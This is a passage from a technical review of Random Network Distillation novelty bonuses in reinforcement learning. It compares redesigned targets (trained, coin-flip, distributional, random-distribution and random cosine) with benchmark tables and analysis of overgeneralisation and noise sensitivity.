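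For RND, the test without a critic comes closest to such a search, but it is a mild version. It trains a single policy network from one random start, so it may miss low-error actions that a search from many starting points would find. Removing the critic also removes the pressure to leave the data. In full training, an unseen action with a falsely low error and an inflated value offers a larger gain than any recorded action, which pushes the policy toward it.

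## Which changes to the networks keep the error informative?

Since 2023, several research groups have redesigned RND's networks, each with a different explanation of what goes wrong. Better benchmark scores only partly support these explanations, because most of the redesigns also change the size of the bonus or come with extra tuning. A change can also have different effects on visited and unseen inputs.

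### Training the target as well

Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš argue in *Self-supervised network distillation* that RND's signal disappears as the predictor adapts, and they attribute this to the target network. A random network gives clearly different outputs for different rooms of Montezuma's Revenge but similar outputs for screens within a room. A predictor that fits some screens from a room therefore has only a small error on the others.

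To measure the fading, they recorded 2,700 screens from their best agent. They trained the predictor only on screens up to a given point and measured its error on later ones. RND's error gave a useful signal early on but converged to zero. This comes close to the measurement missing from the 2018 Atari runs, because later screens can show rooms the predictor has not yet trained on.

However, later screens can also show rooms the agent has already visited, where the error should fall. The preprocessing may also have contributed. For RND, the program subtracted a running mean from each screen but did not divide by the standard deviation, and poor normalisation can leave a frozen target network's outputs nearly constant.

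Pecháč and colleagues train the target alongside the predictor so that it tells similar screens apart. They tried three training objectives:

- **Distance.** Two noisy copies of one screen should get the same output, and two different screens should get outputs a squared distance of 1 apart.
- **Neighbours.** The target's features for consecutive screens should match each other better than they match those of other screens.
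- **Spread.** Consecutive screens should get similar outputs, but each output should vary across a batch of screens, and different outputs should be uncorrelated.

The experimenters counted every increase in a game's score as a reward of 1. The table gives the average total reward per episode over about nine runs. The last four games are from Procgen, a set of games with generated levels. For these, the experimenters used levels on which an ordinary agent had never scored.

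| Game | RND | Distance | Neighbours | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5.33 | 8.87 | 7.76 | 8.45 |
| Gravitar | 6.63 | 4.73 | 5.89 | 10.05 |
| Venture | 11.18 | 9.71 | 9.54 | 11.36 |
| Private Eye | 2.41 | 6.44 | 3.79 | 5.93 |
| Solaris | 3.84 | 3.96 | 11.61 | 10.85 |
| Caveflyer | 0.00 | 7.28 | 10.86 | 11.14 |
| Coinrun | 0.25 | 9.40 | 9.40 | 2.55 |
| Jumper | 0.03 | 9.22 | 9.76 | 9.76 |
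| Climber | 1.00 | 4.63 | 1.48 | 6.62 |

The gains on the Procgen levels are too large to be due to chance, and on every game in the table at least one version matched or beat RND. But no version was best everywhere, and two of the three did worse than RND on Gravitar and Venture. On Solaris, an agent with no bonus scored 8.08, more than twice RND's score, so beating RND there is weak evidence that a bonus helps.

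In the recording test, the error with a trained target stayed high on unseen screens and peaked when a new room was coming up. The error was high partly because the trained targets had larger outputs. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average length of the target's output vector was 1.93 for RND and between 4.85 and 6.41 for the trained targets, so the same relative error would give a squared error 6 to 11 times as large. The trained target also keeps changing, so the predictor can never fully match it, even on familiar screens.

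Another measurement suggests that the trained targets also differ in a way that matters for overgeneralisation. Pecháč and colleagues fed 10,000 screens to each target and measured how much its outputs varied along each independent direction. For RND on Montezuma's Revenge, the median was 24 and the 95th percentile 778, so a few directions held most of the variation. The spread objective made the variation much more even, with figures of 8,429 and 25,634. These figures also measure how the target's variance is divided among patterns across the screens. A more even division probably leaves more variance in patterns that the predictor learns slowly, where an error can survive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the neighbours objective did better than RND on Montezuma's Revenge with almost the same median, 26.

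All versions failed on Pitfall!, whose rooms look alike and contain many moving objects. The bonus fell very slowly there because the objects kept producing new screens. A target that is more sensitive to small differences also responds to irrelevant ones.

### Labels that count visits

To make the bonus follow visit counts more closely, *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) replaces the fixed target with coin flips. Each time the agent visits a state, the program draws a random label of +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict it. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the labels so far, and the expected square of that average is exactly 1/n after n visits.

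After four visits, for example, the average is 0 with probability 3/8, ±0.5 with probability 1/2 and ±1 with probability 1/8. The expected square is 0.25/2 + 1/8 = 0.25, which matches 1/n for n = 4. A single coin is unreliable because its average is often 0, which would imply infinitely many visits. The network therefore predicts many coins at once. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), which applies the method to language-model reasoning, points out that each coin gives an independent estimate of the same 1/n, so averaging the estimates reduces the noise.

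In RND, a stronger optimiser brings the error on visited states to zero sooner. With coin flips, even a perfect fit gives the inverse of the visit count, which falls only as fast as visits accumulate. An unseen state, however, has no labels, so the network's output there depends on how it generalises, and an output of 0 would make the state look thoroughly explored. The network can easily learn to output 0 because doing so barely raises the loss. On a state with 100 visits, the expected loss per coin is 1 for predicting 0 and 0.99 for predicting the exact average.

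Yang, Tao and colleagues combined this idea with RND in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*. They use the term "bonus inconsistency" for two problems with RND. Before training, it gives very different bonuses to different states for no reason, and after long training, it has trouble telling common inputs from rare ones.

Their method, distributional RND, is the variant with N fixed random targets, usually ten, that Jeong and colleagues tested on spirals and crescents. On each visit, the program picks one target at random and trains the predictor on its output. Let μ(x) be the average of the targets' outputs at x and B(x) the average of their squares. The bonus for one output is

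α(f̂ − μ)² + (1 − α)√[(f̂² − μ²)/(B − μ²)].

The expression under the square root has an expected value of 1/n if the predictor has learned the exact average of its labels. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.9.

The first term should do little about overgeneralisation. In the cross-kernel formula, averaging ten independent targets divides the target's kernel by ten. If the predictor starts at zero and noise in the labels is ignored, this divides the error by ten at every input, so the ratios between states' errors stay the same. The paper's argument about initial bonuses has the same limitation. The paper proves that for linear networks whose weights are independent and have equal variance, the expected bonus before training is proportional to (1 + 1/N)‖x‖². Going from one target to ten therefore cuts both the bonuses and the differences between states by 45%. The program rescales the bonus anyway,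 so the relative differences remain.

On two-dimensional inputs, the measured initial gain was larger than this calculation suggests. Yang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the bonuses were from a uniform distribution before training and from 1/√n after it. Over 100 datasets, the change lowered the divergence from 0.038 to 0.007 before training and from 0.095 to 0.048 after. The predictor had one more layer than the targets, which could explain part of the initial gain. In a separate comparison after training, the divergence was 0.070 for the first term and 0.040 for the second, the count estimate, which therefore seems to account for most of the later improvement.

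The count estimate is noisy, however. Suppose two targets output 1 and 3 at some state. Then μ = 2, B = 5 and B − μ² = 1. After one visit, the predictor has learned either 1 or 3, so the expression under the square root is either −3 or 5. Their average is 1, which is correct, but neither value is close to it, and −3 has no real square root.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reduce this noise in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*. Their program draws each label from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ, instead of choosing among fixed networks. The count estimate is (f̂ − μ)²/σ². In the example with two targets, the estimate is 1 whether the predictor has learned 1 or 3. They prove that, for a single output after n visits, the estimate has mean 1/n and variance 2/n², whereas the estimate in distributional RND has variance 2/n² + 4μ²/(nσ²). With μ = σ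 = 1 and 100 visits, both estimates average 0.01, but their standard deviations are 0.014 and 0.20. Using 64 outputs divides both standard deviations by 8.

The bonus therefore decays at a known rate on visited states, provided that the predictor has learned the average of its labels. The bonus is the squared distance from μ, which falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n that matches an agent's remaining uncertainty about a state. If σ is close to zero, the labels stop varying and the method becomes RND.

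Fang and colleagues also give an upper limit on the bonus, made up of σ²/n and the expected squared distance between the current predictor and the ideal one. They assume that the current predictor is independent of its training labels. Without that assumption, the stated limit must be doubled. An upper limit can't rule out overgeneralisation, where the bonus on an unseen state is too low.

The settings listed for the experiments, μ = 1 and σ = 1, may even make overgeneralisation easier. If μ is the same for every state, the predictor can match it everywhere by learning a constant, which needs only the biases in its last layer. Fang and colleagues found that a mean of 1 worked better than 0 or 0.5, and suggest that it gives unseen states an initial bonus close to 1. Unseen states keep that bonus only if the predictor's output on them stays near its starting value while training moves its output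 to 1 on visited states.

### What the count-based methods gain

Random distribution distillation scored 8,238 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 6,828 for distributional RND and 5,494 for RND. On Private Eye, the scores were 11,223, 6,057 and 3,318, respectively. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, RND scored 0, distributional RND 122 and random distribution distillation 192. Distributional RND scored highest on Gravitar. These gains show that the bonus helps an agent learn, but they don't show that it is high in rooms the agent has never reached. The bonus may instead fade at a better rate. That rate also matters in ordinary RND, and researchers limit the predictor's training for this reason.

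Offline learning is a harder test, because the policy looks for unseen actions with a low penalty. Yang and colleagues varied the balance between their two terms on three D4RL datasets:

| Penalty | Average score |
|---|---|
| RND | 83.0 |
| First term only | 84.0 |
| Both terms, α = 0.9 | 87.2 |
| Both terms, α = 0.5 | 60.1 |
| Count estimate only | 39.8 |

The first term alone was hardly better than RND, as expected from the argument about averaged targets. The count estimate helped as a small correction but failed on its own. One reason may be that 1/n is undefined for actions that never occur in the data, so the penalty on those actions depends on how the predictor generalises.

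Distributional RND also made some results more stable. On the medium-sized AntMaze task where RND's scores had varied widely, it averaged 86.2 with a standard deviation of 5.4. But Yang and colleagues tuned the penalty weights for each dataset, using values from 0.05 to 20 on locomotion tasks. These weights can matter more than the choice of method. On one dataset, lowering one weight from 3 to 1 reduced the score from 109.6 to 61.3.

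### A target that varies faster

Jeong and colleagues change how smoothly the target varies, so that more of its variation lies in patterns that the predictor learns slowly. They replace the target network with random cosine waves. Output j is

fⱼ(x) = √2 cos(ωⱼ · x + bⱼ),

where each entry of ωⱼ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/α, and bⱼ is uniform between 0 and 2π. (This α is unrelated to the weight in distributional RND.) Neither ωⱼ nor bⱼ changes during training. The predictor remains an ordinary neural network.

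The bandwidth α sets how fast the target varies. With one input and α = 1, a typical wave repeats about every 6.3 units, and with α = 0.25 about every 1.6. The target's kernel is the covariance between its values at two inputs, x and x′. Averaging over bⱼ leaves cos(ωⱼ · (x − x′)), and averaging over ωⱼ then gives exp(−d²/(2α²)), where d is the distance between the inputs. A designer can therefore choose the kernel directly instead of accepting the one a random network happens to have.

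This target addresses the cause of the circle and spiral failures, because a smaller α makes its value in a gap less predictable from the surrounding data. On two-dimensional datasets, the new target separated the data from their surroundings much more clearly than standard RND did. Jeong and colleagues also tried three other kernels that fall with distance and saw no significant difference, so the benefit seems to come from the target's fast variation rather than the cosine formula itself.

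The D4RL averages, over ten runs per dataset, also improved:

| Penalty used with SAC | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Distributional RND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| Random cosine target | 87.8 | 76.6 |

The scores for the first two methods come from earlier papers. The cosine target scores slightly higher than distributional RND, and almost a third of the difference on locomotion comes from a single walker dataset, where the score rose from 91.0 to 101.7. On AntMaze, the cosine target did no better than ReBRAC, which doesn't use a novelty score.

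Jeong and colleagues tuned the bandwidth and penalty weight for each dataset, searching over 15 combinations for locomotion and 160 for AntMaze, so part of the gain may come from the search. On three of the six AntMaze tasks, they chose a bandwidth of 0.001. At that bandwidth, the target's values at two inputs only 0.01 apart have a correlation of exp(−50), which is practically zero. Unless the data are packed extremely closely, what the predictor learns from one input can't carry over to its neighbours, and recorded actions should look almost as unfamiliar as others. The good scores on those tasks are therefore weak evidence that the penalty measured support.

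A later rule narrows the search for the bandwidth α to three values. The program standardises each input dimension, computes the median distance between pairs of data points, and sets α to 1/2, 1/3 or 1/5 of that distance. With 1/2 alone, results were comparable to the best tuned bandwidth on 10 of 17 locomotion datasets. Trying both 1/2 and 1/3 was enough for 14, and adding 1/5 covered all 17. For two points at the median distance, the three fractions give correlations of about 0.14, 0.01 and 0.000004, respectively.

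The best bandwidth also depends on how the error is used. On three offline datasets of random behaviour, raising α from 0.5 to 2 increased the average score from 23.3 to 27.4. In online robot-arm tasks, agents with α = 2 took 76% longer to reach a 50% success rate than those with α = 1. These results are consistent with an offline policy needing a smooth slope back to the data and an explorer benefiting from a sharp boundary between visited and unvisited states.

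### When noise looks new

A target that varies too fast treats irrelevant changes as novelty. Jeong and colleagues analyse an observation that consists of the true state and q extra numbers of random noise, each with standard deviation σ. For two observations of the same state, the average correlation between the target's values is

(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2).

The next table uses q = 10 and σ = 0.1. Its last column gives the correlation between two states at distance 1 when there is no noise.

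| Bandwidth α | Same state, different noise | Different states at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | almost 0 |

With α = 2, the noise barely changes the target's output, but the two different states also get similar outputs. With α = 0.1, each view of the same state gets an almost unrelated output. The predictor then has to learn each view separately, and the agent can keep collecting a bonus by watching the noise, as with a noisy TV. A value near 0.5 is a compromise in this example, but with more noise there may be no good value.

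Jeong and colleagues suggest using a large bandwidth for noisy inputs and a small one for those that matter. This requires knowing which inputs are noisy and which matter. In a game, the same pixels can show a meaningless flicker in one room and a key in another, so a separate bandwidth for each pixel would not be enough.

### How the redesigns fare against a stronger optimiser

The cosine target addresses overgeneralisation most directly, because it changes how well the data predict the target's values on states outside the data. Training the target can have a similar effect, but it also enlarges the error and keeps it from settling. Distributional RND and random distribution distillation mainly change how the bonus depends on visits and how consistent it is across states. If the predictor matches μ on an unseen state, random distribution distillation gives no bonus there, and both terms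 of the distributional RND bonus are zero too.

Burda and colleagues' objection starts from the premise that some setting of the predictor's weights copies the target exactly. The cosine target also makes that premise false, because a ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces and can't equal a cosine wave everywhere, although a large one can come close within a limited range. However, the predictor may then be unable to fit the target perfectly even on familiar inputs.

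The cosine target is easier to identify for an unrestricted algorithm given the target's form, although it is harder to extrapolate for gradient descent on an ordinary network. With 23 input numbers, each output depends on only 24 unknowns, the entries of ωⱼ and the value of bⱼ. By Sontag's theorem, exact outputs at 49 random inputs would determine the whole wave.

The offline experiments don't test a strong optimiser of either kind. For the locomotion tasks, Yang et al. and Jeong et al. both trained the predictor with a learning rate of 0.000001, a thousandth of the policy's.
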